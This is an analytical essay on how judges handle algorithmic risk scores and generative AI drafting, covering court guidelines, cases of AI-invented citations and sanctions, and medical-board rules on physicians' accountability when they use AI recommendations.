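Court opinions describe judges who handled risk scores in very different ways. Guise's judge apparently followed a score without understanding what it was for. Roberts discounted one because she could not see its basis. At Allen's second sentencing, the judge was at first "uncertain as to the meaning" of the assessment and needed an explanation from the corrections department. The assessment rated Allen low for violence and moderate to high for "future victimization". It also described him as unemployed or unemployable, although he was working as a prison barber for 58 cents an hour.

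The sentencing judge heard about Allen's job and his 2,000 hours of training, and reduced the minimum to 60%, partly because Allen had been "positive" in prison. The Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the sentence in *State of Iowa v. Ryan Matthew Allen* (2025). It thought the tool might be meant to count only work in the community, which would make the entry correct. The sentencing judge handled the problem well by giving Allen credit for his progress in prison, a specific fact that the score appeared to leave out, without deciding whether the form was wrong.

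Allen's appeal also shows how easily an error in a score can go uncorrected. He argued that the tool had added two points for multiple current charges when he faced only one, and four points for a two-decade-old probation revocation. The court refused to consider either complaint because he had not raised it at sentencing, although anyone with the charging document could have quickly checked the number of charges.

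Another Iowa judge departed from a favorable prediction. In *State v. Campie*, a defense expert considered a man who had committed an offense against a minor statistically unlikely to reoffend. The judge accepted this but still sentenced him to up to ten years in prison, citing deterrence and "his failure to recognize the seriousness of the offense". The Iowa Court of Appeals affirmed in 2025.

Deterrence is a good reason to depart, because a prediction about one man does not show what will discourage others. His failure to recognize the seriousness of the offense is harder to classify, because the judge said only that it "raises concerns". This could mean that the failure made him deserve more punishment, in which case the prediction was irrelevant. It could also mean that the failure made him more dangerous, but that would be a personal impression set against a statistical estimate, and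 the research on experts and formulas gives little reason to trust such an impression.

These cases cannot establish how often judges depart from scores. Defendants appeal sentences they consider too harsh, so a case in which the judge gave probation despite a high score is unlikely to produce an opinion. Published opinions therefore overrepresent judges who followed high scores or rejected low ones. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the law professor Christopher Slobogin expected high scores to make prison more likely in practice, even though the *Loomis* court said they could not be determinative. Guise's case fits that prediction, but it is only one case.

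Research on bail provides better evidence that recommendations change what judges do. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) reports that a 2023 study by Albright isolated the causal effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how judges weigh risks. Bail findings may not carry over to sentencing. A bail judge mainly predicts whether someone will return to court and stay out of trouble, which is close to what the tool estimates, so a departure usually means that the judge doubts the estimate. A sentencing judge can accept the estimate and still depart from it for another reason, as Campie's judge did in citing deterrence.

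Whether judges improve decisions by departing from a risk score depends on how good the score is. Humerick cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, which found that COMPAS was no more accurate than laypeople recruited online and did worse than their pooled answers. If a tool and a judge are equally accurate and make independent errors, each is right in half of the cases where they disagree. The judge then needs only a modest reason to depart from the score, though equal accuracy gives no reason to prefer a hunch to it.

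### When departing costs the judge more

A judge may fully understand a score, have good reason to think it wrong in a particular case, and follow it anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess modeled this problem mathematically. In their main example, a judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. An algorithm recommends one or the other, based on patterns in a large database. The judge also has information the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answers questions in court.

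The judge can mistakenly jail someone who would have appeared in court and committed no crime, or release someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear. McLaughlin and Spiess call the harm from the first mistake *c*<sub>I</sub> and the harm from the second *c*<sub>II</sub>. A judge who cares only about these harms should release the defendant whenever the chance of a crime or failure to appear is no more than *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cutoff is 50%.

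McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal penalty, Δ<sub>II</sub>, which the judge bears only after releasing someone against a recommendation to jail and turning out to be wrong. It could come from an audit, public anger or the judge's own regret. The cutoff for release against the recommendation falls to *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>II</sub>). If the penalty is as large as each of the two harms, the cutoff drops from 50% to 33%. A judge who considers the recommendation, listens to the defendant and puts the chance of trouble at 40% would then order jail, even though release would be the better decision.

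This is different from automation bias, because the judge does not overestimate the algorithm. The 40% already reflects the recommendation. The judge thinks the case through, reaches a conclusion, and then acts against it for self-protection. Writing down a provisional decision before seeing the score would reveal what the judge originally thought, but it would not make it safer to depart from the recommendation.

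The model can include a similar penalty for jailing someone whom the algorithm would have released. In practice that penalty is probably much smaller, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. A judge may read about a mistaken release in the newspaper but may never learn that jailing someone was a mistake.

A simple example from the same paper makes it possible to calculate how much useful information goes to waste. The judge and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will cause trouble if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Each therefore has half of the evidence. Suppose both mistakes are equally harmful and the algorithm recommends jail whenever its own number is above one half. The results for 10,000 defendants are:

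| How the judge decides | Wrongly jailed | Wrongly released | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without any recommendation | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Combines the recommendation with private information | 625 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Does the same, but with the personal cost above | 868 | 451 | 1,319 |
| Always follows the recommendation | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

A judge who uses the recommendation freely makes half as many mistakes as one who decides alone, but a judge who always follows it loses all of that benefit because their own half of the evidence has no effect. The personal consequences in the third row raise the total number of mistakes by only about 6%, but raise the number of people wrongly jailed by 39%. A court that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice the change, and one that tracked only crimes by released defendants would think that decisions had improved.

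The figures depend on the example's assumptions, particularly that the judge's information is as good as the algorithm's and that the judge interprets it correctly. If the judge's impressions were mostly noise, discouraging departures could improve decisions. The model also cannot show how strongly the risk of blame affects real judges, but it shows why a formal right to disagree with a score may not be enough. Judges in all four states have that right, but none of the states' rules protects them from blame for using it.

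McLaughlin and Spiess propose that if judges are too reluctant to release people against a recommendation to jail, the algorithm should recommend jail less often. It could also return "don't know" in uncertain cases, or withhold the score, so that the judge has no recommendation to go against. Withholding scores loses information, but not much in borderline cases, where the score adds little and the judge's private information is most likely to decide the outcome. The proposal would be awkward in Iowa, where judges must consider a validated assessment for some crimes and a case can be sent back if the assessment is missing.

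### The fairness of selective departure

The Iowa and Wisconsin opinions are more consistent with judges departing from risk scores selectively than with judges accepting every score. Judges in these cases discounted a score they could not evaluate, gave credit for progress in prison, and rejected favorable predictions. If that pattern is common, rubber-stamping may be a smaller danger at sentencing than critics of *Loomis* feared. But judges may be unfair in choosing which defendants' scores to depart from.

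Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants have the same high risk score, and a judge departs from the score by granting probation to 30 of the white defendants and 15 of the Black defendants. The white defendants were twice as likely to benefit from the judge's discretion, whereas always following the score would at least have treated people with equal scores equally. This disparity exists even though the judge followed the score in 155 of 200 cases, or 78%, which looks like healthy independence, and may have given a sincere reason for each departure, such as a steady job or a supportive family.

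Unequal departures can add to unequal errors in the score itself, such as those ProPublica found in COMPAS. Humerick reports that in Broward County, Florida, the program rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe answered that Black and white defendants with high scores were similarly likely to reoffend. Both claims can be true because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending, and computer scientists showed that no algorithm could meet both standards of fairness on those data.

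Northpointe's defense, that equal scores mean roughly equal risk regardless of race, makes unequal departures harder to justify. If it is right, a judge who departs twice as often for white defendants cannot explain the difference by the scores and has to point to other facts in the cases. Those facts may really differ; for example, more of the white defendants might have had jobs waiting for them. But the judge might also have asked white defendants about work more often, or found their answers more believable.

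A court system cannot tell which of these happened from the reasons given in individual cases. It would have to compare departure rates among people with the same score and similar charges, and then look at how often they reoffended. If Black defendants who got probation reoffended much less often than white defendants who did, that would suggest the judge had demanded stronger evidence before departing for Black defendants. The comparison would still leave out everyone the judge sent to prison.

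## Judges who draft or decide with generative AI

A judge who receives a risk score still has to write the reasons for the sentence. When a judge gives a generative AI system a case file and asks for a ruling, the system also supplies the reasons, arranging facts to support the result and citing earlier cases. Crossing out every mention of the tool is a useful check on a sentencing statement, but it does not help here because the tool may have written the entire ruling.

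### Why it matters who writes the reasons

Writing reasons is one way judges test their decisions. In April 2026, the Cour supérieure du Québec annulled an arbitrator's award that cited invented authorities, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*. Justice Martin Sheehan recalled the province's Court of Appeal observing that people who try to justify a first impression in writing often discover that it was wrong.

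Suppose a judge leans toward the tenant in an eviction case but cannot reconcile that result with one clause in the lease. This difficulty is a reason to think again. If the judge asks a program to write a ruling for the tenant, it will probably find some way around the clause, and it could write an equally fluent ruling for the landlord. A persuasive draft is therefore almost no evidence that the tenant should win, since the program is about as likely to produce one when that result is wrong as when it is right. If the judge instead asks the program who should win, the answer may be good evidence, but the judge still has to weigh the case.

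Many American judges have law clerks draft their opinions, so the loss of this test is not enough to rule out AI drafts. Sheehan accepted that decision-makers may use researchers, clerks and notes from the parties' lawyers, provided they remain responsible for the writing. A good clerk who has read the file can also tell the judge that the planned ruling does not work. A program may do the same if the judge asks it to look for problems, but it may also just write what the judge requested.

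The judge's input to the drafter therefore matters more than whether the drafter is human. A judge who has decided the case and dictates the main reasons has already done most of the weighing, while one who hands over the file and waits for a draft has done none of it and must then start from a text that argues for one side.

### What the rules let a judge hand over

Courts and judges' groups have published several sets of rules and guidance since the start of 2025. They agree that the judge must make the decision, but they differ on using AI to research, summarize and write reasons.

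The US federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all their judges and staff on July 31, 2025. In a letter to the Senate, the director of the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) wrote that the guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, to AI and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. It is unclear from his summary whether writing the reasons for a decision is a core function.

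Five judges and a professor wrote the guidelines in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), which the Sedona Conference published. The guidelines warn that a judge who gets analysis from AI may rely on material that the parties had no chance to rebut. The Kansas City livestock agencies won on a similar complaint in 1938, because they had not seen the findings that officials proposed to the Secretary of Agriculture.

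The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board, in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), accepts that AI may be useful for preliminary drafting and does not limit this to routine orders. It expects judges to understand the technology even if they never use it. Following the guidance may count in a judge's favor in a disciplinary case.

The D.C. courts' July 2025 policy, which Murph (2026) quotes in *Guardrails First*, forbids users to "delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool". But a guide for the courts' support staff permits using AI to predict case outcomes. A predicted outcome is close to a recommended one, so a judge who sees it before deciding should treat it as cautiously as a risk score.

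New York's interim AI policy took effect in October 2025. Judges may use only approved programs and must take training, as the state courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence explains in its *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). Approval means that a program is technologically safe, but a judge must still consider whether it suits the task.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment was of the chatbots available in October 2025, and it is a weaker reason now that models reason much better.

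Quebec's courts (the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec) adopted the strictest text, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, on August 31, 2026. Under it, no judge may delegate any part of a decision to generative AI, however sophisticated. The courts argue that AI does not understand law, a claim that becomes harder to defend as models improve. They also argue that AI cannot answer for a decision, which holds however well the models reason.

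| Rules | What a judge may hand over | What the judge should keep |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Tasks that each court may define, if someone verifies all output | Deciding cases and other core functions |
| Dixon and colleagues | Research, summaries, timelines, routine administrative orders, editing of draft opinions | Judicial decisions |
| Pennsylvania | Preliminary research and drafting | Credibility findings and decisions |
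| D.C. | Research, document review, transcription | Decision-making |
| New York | Suitable tasks for approved programs, but general-purpose ones are unsuitable for legal research and writing | Judgment, discretion and decisions |
| England and Wales | Summaries and administrative work | Reading the underlying documents, legal analysis and most research |
| Quebec | Timelines, purely descriptive summaries, searches within a given document | Legal reasoning, weighing evidence and writing the reasons |

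Most of these texts rely heavily on verification, which works best against false statements. An AI draft in the eviction case could correctly list four late payments and cite only genuine precedents, but omit that the landlord had accepted late rent for years. Every sentence would pass a check, and only a judge who knows the file would notice the omission. This is why the English instruction to always read the underlying documents is useful.

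Quebec's guidelines try to prevent such omissions by limiting what a program may do. It may report what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible. This distinction is hard to maintain, since a program that reduces two hours of testimony to one page has to leave most of it out, and anyone who reads only that page in effect treats the rest as irrelevant. The guidelines therefore require the judge to check the summary against notes, a recording or a transcript, and acknowledge that this may cancel the time saved.

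Quebec also advises judges not to use AI to correct the language of a draft judgment, a use that Dixon and colleagues allow. The advice is meant to protect confidentiality, since the courts had no approved secure tool and did not want judges to put drafts into outside ones. A judge who has worked out and written the reasons loses no independence by having a program fix the grammar.

The Quebec guidelines are strictly worded, but they are recommendations. The courts' four chief judges still called them a strong step when announcing them in the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), and said that generative AI could not do the work of judging "même en partie" (even in part).

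### Deciding first and asking afterwards

The most practical part of the Quebec guidelines is an optional checklist for judges to confirm that they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using generated text as the starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking. Such a record would be good evidence of independent judgment, much like the memorandum that the judge in *Anderson* wrote before seeing a lawyer's draft. But judges' deliberations are secret, so the losing party would probably never see it.

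Colombia's Corte Constitucional had to decide whether a judge had reached a decision before using ChatGPT. In January 2023, the judge had upheld an order exempting an autistic boy from medical copayments and had copied ChatGPT's answers to several questions into the ruling. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the court found no breach of due process. The judge had first set out a position, the constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, then resolved the case, and only afterward announced the use of ChatGPT and reproduced its answers.

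The court inferred from the order of the ruling's contents that the judge had reached a decision before asking ChatGPT. A judge who had asked ChatGPT first could have written the ruling in the same order. The inference was still reasonable, because another judge had already reached the same result and a precedent supported it, so ChatGPT probably made little difference. But the court found that the judge had not fully met its standards of transparency and responsibility. It set out twelve principles for later cases, including verification, human control and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning.

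Justice Sheehan reached the opposite conclusion about the Quebec arbitrator, who in his view had probably delegated his authority to AI and given up his role of reviewing the result. A care home had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from a public health agency, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the home gave notice of the dispute too late. In his own legal reasoning, the arbitrator cited an article that nobody could find and four decisions that did not exist.

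The false citations prove that the arbitrator did not check them, but they are weaker evidence that a program decided the case. He might have concluded for himself that the notice was late, then asked a program for supporting authorities. Sheehan still had a good reason to annul the award, because the invented decisions were central to the arbitrator's reasoning and a proper search for real ones might have changed the arbitrator's mind. Sheehan added that a court might forgive minimal AI use or an error on a less important issue.

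### How many federal judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of US federal judges. The survey was emailed to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the study population, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use (30%), followed by document review (15.5%).

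Very few judges reported using AI for drafting or decisions. Of the 110 who answered the question about tasks, two used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions". The survey did not define these phrases, so the two judges who reported using AI to "make decisions" may have meant anything from scheduling to rulings.

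Two judges are too few to support a national estimate. Even if the respondents were typical, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 110 judges nationwide. They may well be atypical, because more than three-quarters of the sample did not answer, and a judge who lets a program decide cases has an obvious reason not to respond. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, reporting that they used at least one of the listed tools and then saying that they did not use AI in their work.

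About 40% of the judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but some did not know whether their staff used it. One judge said a clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI program for its own version. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI's version were fake. Nearly a quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI use in chambers, and only a fifth formally prohibited it.

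### The orders that judges had to withdraw

Staff had used AI in both of the best-known American failures. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey released a decision in a securities case against CorMedix. In a letter to the Senate quoted by FedScoop, Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research "without authorization, without disclosure" and against the policies of both the chambers and the law school. He withdrew the decision and blamed human error for its release.

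The following month, Judge Henry Wingate issued a restraining order against a Mississippi law limiting the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion in schools. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in his opinion he attributed invented text to the state law and treated people who were not parties as litigants. He first called these "clerical errors". In a letter to the Senate, he explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesize information on the docket.

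Wingate said the posted order was an early draft that had skipped the usual review, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Both judges withdrew their rulings only after litigants pointed out the errors. Wingate's chambers now has every draft independently reviewed and prints every case the draft cites, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*.

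Neither episode shows that a program decided the case. Wingate may have decided to grant the restraining order himself before his chambers posted the wrong draft. But the draft referred to people who were not parties, which suggests that he had not compared it with the file, as the absent witness suggested of the judge in *Jefferson v. Upton*. The new safeguards should catch invented cases, but they do less to ensure that the judge has weighed the dispute, because a printed copy of a case shows only that the case exists.

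In Georgia, an appeals court overturned a divorce decree after finding that the trial judge's order relied on fake cases, according to the ABA Journal. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told the ABA Journal that judges' mistakes are worse than lawyers' because "when judges do it, it becomes the law." Invented cases can also reach a ruling through a lawyer's draft that the judge adopts, so judges who never use a chatbot still need to check the citations.

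### Appeals, complaints and lawsuits

A litigant who believes a judge signed an AI draft without reading it can appeal, but an appeals court mostly looks for errors in the ruling, so the ruling will probably survive if the draft is accurate and the result is sound. Sheehan acknowledged that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold a decision that contained no legal error even if the decision-maker had breached the procedure, though he did not have to settle the point.

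Sheehan's own case was the reverse. The arbitrator's result may have been correct, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had enforced a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. But Quebec courts cannot reexamine the merits of an arbitration award, so Sheehan considered whether the parties had received the procedure they agreed to, including a decision by the arbitrator they had chosen. A litigant in court has just as strong an interest in having the judge decide, but an appeal protects that interest less.

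Suing the judge for damages is unlikely to work. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant sued a state judge in federal court in Nevada, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling in his case. He argued that she had delegated all of her decision-making, so the ruling was not a judicial act and she had no immunity. Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit in August 2026. She assumed the allegation was true, which nobody has established, and still found the state judge immune.

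US judges are immune from damages suits even for mistaken or malicious rulings, unless the act was not judicial or the judge clearly lacked all jurisdiction. Courts decide whether an act was judicial by considering whether judges normally perform it, whether it happened in chambers, whether it concerned a pending case, and whether it arose from dealings with the judge in an official capacity. Navarro reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function. How the judge arrived at the ruling is not part of the test.

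Her decision does not make it acceptable to let AI decide a case. In *Reason*, the law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out that litigants can still appeal, seek a writ such as mandamus from a higher state court, or file a disciplinary complaint. The immunity rule is sensible for much the same reason as the *Morgan* rule against questioning officials. But litigants usually can't see the judge's drafts or chatbot history, so delegation will be hard to prove in an appeal, writ petition, or complaint unless the ruling contains obvious errors.

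### New York's bill on invented authorities

In November 2026, New York state senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill to discipline judges over AI errors. According to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026), the bill would make it misconduct for a judge's order to contain "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or cases that do not exist. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate how culpable the judge was and whether the fabricated authority affected the outcome, then decide whether to sanction the judge. Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session.

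The bill punishes judges for citing fake cases but does not forbid them to use AI. A judge who had a program decide a case and signed the draft unread would commit no misconduct under the bill if every citation was real, and the bill would give the commission no new reason to investigate. Yet a judge who spent a week weighing the evidence could be investigated over one fake case that a clerk had added, although the commission could be lenient because it must consider culpability.

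Invented citations are easy to prove, but they will become a less reliable sign of delegation as tools improve. Chambers can already use software to check citations before an order goes out, so a judge who has not thought about the case can still produce a ruling that cites only real authorities.

The bill would be more useful if the commission could also investigate credible evidence that a judge had let a program decide a case. The commission could then ask for drafts and chatbot records, which might show whether the judge gave the program a conclusion or asked it for one. Because this would intrude on the secrecy of deliberations, the commission should need strong evidence before opening an inquiry.

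### What judges who use AI say for it

Several judges who helped write the Sedona-published guidelines use AI. Schlegel told the ABA Journal that he uses it to search long case records and summarize testimony. The results cite the record, so he can check them. He advises judges to double-check AI's work as they would a first-year law clerk's. This is a good use because finding testimony on page 3,000 takes time but little judgment, and a judge who finds it sooner has more time to consider what it means.

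Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses AI to make timelines and to summarize transcripts for settlement conferences. In technical cases, she also asks it what questions to put to the litigants. "Some of it is junk," she said, but it gives her another angle. If she asks the lawyers a suggested question, both sides can respond openly, and she avoids privately relying on an argument they never saw.

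Schlegel would not let AI make the decision, because he thinks the public wants "a human being struggling through the difficulties of a case". A judge who skips that struggle in a hard case may never discover that the first answer was wrong. The struggle is not valuable for its own sake, since an easy case may need none.

The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) tested careful use of AI with 22 volunteer judges over 14 weeks, before the province's courts adopted their joint guidelines. The judges had nine specialized AI assistants for tasks such as revising text, translating and finding legislation, but could not use them for the final drafting of judgments. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84% thought AI was compatible with judging under a clear governance framework, and 89% said they would be comfortable continuing to use such tools.

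These results are encouraging but limited. The judges had volunteered, the court dropped its plan for a control group, and the survey measured opinions rather than the tools' effect on rulings. Judges in the pilot were also told to treat an AI response as a "starting point", which is reasonable for finding a statute but risky for writing reasons, a use the later checklist discourages.

A judge could also use AI to test a decision after making it. For example, after writing the reasons for ruling in a tenant's favor, the judge could ask an approved, secure program for the landlord's best reply and check each point against the file. If the judge cannot answer a point, the ruling may be wrong. If the reply depends on a new legal argument, the judge should let both sides address it before relying on it.

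## What medical boards require of clinicians who use AI

Doctors who use AI are easier to hold to account than judges who let a program write their rulings, because judges deliberate in secret and are immune from damages suits. Every US state has at least one medical board, and according to Law360, these boards license physicians and investigate complaints. A board can demand a patient's chart, ask the doctor to explain a decision, and take away the doctor's license if the explanation is bad enough.

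The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is a nonprofit that represents about 70 of these boards. Its policies are guidance, and it cannot license or discipline anyone. In April 2024, delegates from its member boards adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a report on what doctors owe their patients when they use AI.

The report is nonbinding, but it matters because FSMB presents it as an application of duties that doctors already have. State laws typically forbid unprofessional conduct and substandard care in general terms, so a board could use FSMB's reasoning against a doctor even if its state has no rule about AI. It is less clear how many boards are ready to do so. Sherman (2026), an FSMB lawyer giving his own views in the talk *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, reported that 24 of 63 boards had put AI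 on a meeting agenda since 2023. Most had not moved beyond awareness.

### Following a recommendation and rejecting one

Medical boards regulate doctors, not software, so the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) holds that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any resulting harm. The closer a tool's work comes to practicing medicine, the more boards should scrutinize a doctor's use of it. Using a program to choose drugs, for example, calls for much more scrutiny than using one to book appointments.

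A physician who follows an AI's treatment plan should be prepared to give a rationale for following it. FSMB warns that adopting the plan without one "may not be within the standard of care", "no matter how positive the outcome may be". The standard of care is the level of skill and care by which boards and courts judge a clinician's conduct. At the end of the same passage, FSMB states without qualification that using an AI's output without applying human judgment is "a violation" of professional duty.

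The difference in wording makes sense. Good clinicians cannot always explain sound conclusions, so a missing rationale is only evidence of a breach, but this does not excuse a physician who never thought about the case.

FSMB does not define human judgment, so a physician who clicks "approve" could claim to have exercised it. The demand for a rationale makes that claim harder to defend. Suppose a program recommends amoxicillin for pneumonia. A physician who writes "AI recommendation reviewed, agree" has given no reason for agreeing. A board could check the physician's reasons if the note instead recorded that the fever and the crackling in the right lung fit pneumonia, and that the patient has taken penicillin before without a reaction. A program could write that note too, so the board would also need to know who wrote it. Sherman suggests keeping a record of what the tool produced and what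 the human changed.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) asks more of a physician who rejects an AI's recommendation than of one who accepts it. A physician who rejects it should document the reason at the time and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly, while one who accepts it only has to be prepared to give a reason. This gives busy physicians a small incentive to agree. The FSMB partly corrects the imbalance by requiring that the chart always reflect how the physician used the tool's result. A board could remove the imbalance entirely by requiring a one-sentence reason in both cases.

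FSMB also writes that physicians who disagree with a recommendation should generally do so because following it would not uphold the standard of care. This is too narrow, because two treatments often both meet the standard, and the physician may prefer the one the program ranked second because the patient dreads a particular side effect. The clause, read strictly, would make the program's choice the default whenever it was acceptable. The word "generally" leaves room for the patient's preferences, but a future version should mention them.

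Physicians cannot always find out why a program made a recommendation. The FSMB would not ban such "black box" tools, since they may help patients a great deal. It expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. It is fair to ask physicians to explain their decision, because they can do so from the patient's file. But asking them to interpret how the tool reached its output invites guesswork. A physician who says that a program "probably noticed the shadow near the lung" may be describing what the physician noticed. Evidence that the program has been accurate on similar patients would be a better basis for trusting it.

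### Records, patients and good outcomes

Other bodies agree that the clinician stays responsible, but they differ in what they want documented. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians and cannot discipline them, holds that the medical record should document any AI use that directly affects care, according to the policies reprinted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026). FSMB also wants the record to include the physician's reasons for departing from the tool's recommendation. The UK's General Medical Council relies mainly on its general standards, which tell doctors to record their findings and decisions whatever tools they used. In Canada, where each province has its own regulator, Alberta's college has issued advice that doctors must check AI-drafted patient records for accuracy.

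A note that a physician used AI helps a hospital trace affected patients if the tool later turns out to be faulty. It doesn't show that the physician exercised judgment, since someone who approved the output without reading it could truthfully write the same note. Only FSMB's demand for reasons addresses whether the physician exercised judgment.

FSMB is stricter than most about telling patients. It wants physicians to obtain consent before applying an AI tool to a patient's care, and to disclose when and how they use it. The AMA ties disclosure to the risk of harm and adds that a patient should be able to request another review by a licensed clinician. Similarly, 2024 guidance from Australia's regulator, Ahpra, bases how much a practitioner should tell patients on how the practitioner uses AI. Ahpra's approach is more workable in a hospital where software sharpens every X-ray, because patients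 who sign a consent form for each program will soon stop reading the forms.

Patients cannot tell from disclosure whether anyone examined the recommendation. The FSMB's rules on informed consent are a better safeguard because they require a physician to be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently. Lackey's oncologist, who could not answer questions about a correct diagnosis, would not meet this requirement.

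FSMB is also unusually explicit that a good outcome does not excuse unexamined acceptance. Ahpra requires practitioners to apply human judgment to any AI output, and the General Medical Council can act on poor practice before it hurts anyone, so both would probably take the same view. The engineers' ethics board did so in the case of the chief engineer who sealed unreviewed plans. But patients seldom complain about treatment that worked, so a board will usually discover a doctor's habit of approving everything only after one of the approvals goes wrong.

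The World Medical Association, an international federation of national medical associations, likewise holds that AI should assist physicians' judgment and not replace it. Individual American boards have mostly been setting up ways to study clinicians' use of AI. Sherman lists a standing AI subcommittee in New Mexico and a new committee in West Virginia. North Dakota's board has bought an AI-assisted tool for its own investigations, so its staff must also avoid rubber-stamping.

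### What malpractice law adds

A malpractice claim requires an injured patient, who must usually show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. A physician who approves forty prescriptions without reading them violates FSMB's rule each time, but nobody has grounds to sue if all forty turn out to be right.

If a patient is hurt, the court considers what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances, including the AI's recommendation. Following the recommendation is no defense if a competent doctor would have seen that it was wrong. A doctor who rejects a recommendation is not negligent merely because it later proved right. In *Skounakis v. Sotillo*, the doctor had to answer for the weight-loss drugs that a program had apparently recommended.

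The standard of care can also change. If most radiologists adopt a program that catches more cancers, a radiologist who refuses to use it may eventually fall below the standard. The AMA opposes penalizing physicians for not using AI while the evidence and standards are still changing, but that position becomes weaker as trials show that more tools work.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest how laypeople would judge these cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four short stories. In each story, an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. A physician who rejected advice to give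 nonstandard care, and gave standard care instead, got no comparable benefit.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

That reaction is partly reasonable, because a program's alert is evidence that a careful radiologist could have seen the bleed. But people who react this way overlook the false alarms that the same radiologist correctly dismissed. A radiologist who expects jurors to reason this way has a motive to agree with every alert and order another scan, whatever the patient needs. McLaughlin and Spiess modeled the same pressure on judges who fear blame for releasing someone against a recommendation. Real juries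 may be more careful, though, because they hear expert witnesses and deliberate, whereas the participants only read a short story.

The written reasons that FSMB wants can help or hurt a clinician in court. A note that a radiologist saw the alert and dismissed it proves that the radiologist had a warning. If the note also explains that the bright spot was a calcification already visible on a scan three years earlier, it is probably the radiologist's best defense.

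Boards do not seem to have tested FSMB's clause on human judgment in any prominent disciplinary case. They could more easily charge a doctor with keeping inadequate medical records, which was the basis for 6% of all disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, according to FSMB. A doctor who signs an AI-written note describing an examination that never took place has kept an inadequate record, and a board can prove that without establishing what the doctor was thinking. Some boards may still miss such cases, and Sherman urged regulators to check whether their complaint process would identify one as involving AI.

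### Responsibility for tools that clinicians did not choose

Many clinicians object that boards hold them responsible for software that someone else bought and that they cannot inspect. FSMB writes that physicians accept responsibility for responding appropriately to an AI's recommendations "once a physician chooses to use AI", but many physicians never make that choice. According to *Advancing Medical Regulation*, 74% of the country's physicians are now employees, and an employer may build an AI program into the records system that everyone has to use.

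FSMB also expects physicians to know about a tool's design and training data. A hospital doctor who uses a dozen tools could hardly learn all this even if the vendors published everything. FSMB recommends that hospitals and insurers that select tools educate physicians about them, share reports on each tool's performance, and review the tools regularly. But medical boards have authority over licensees, so they can discipline a physician for misusing a tool but generally not a hospital for withholding the report.

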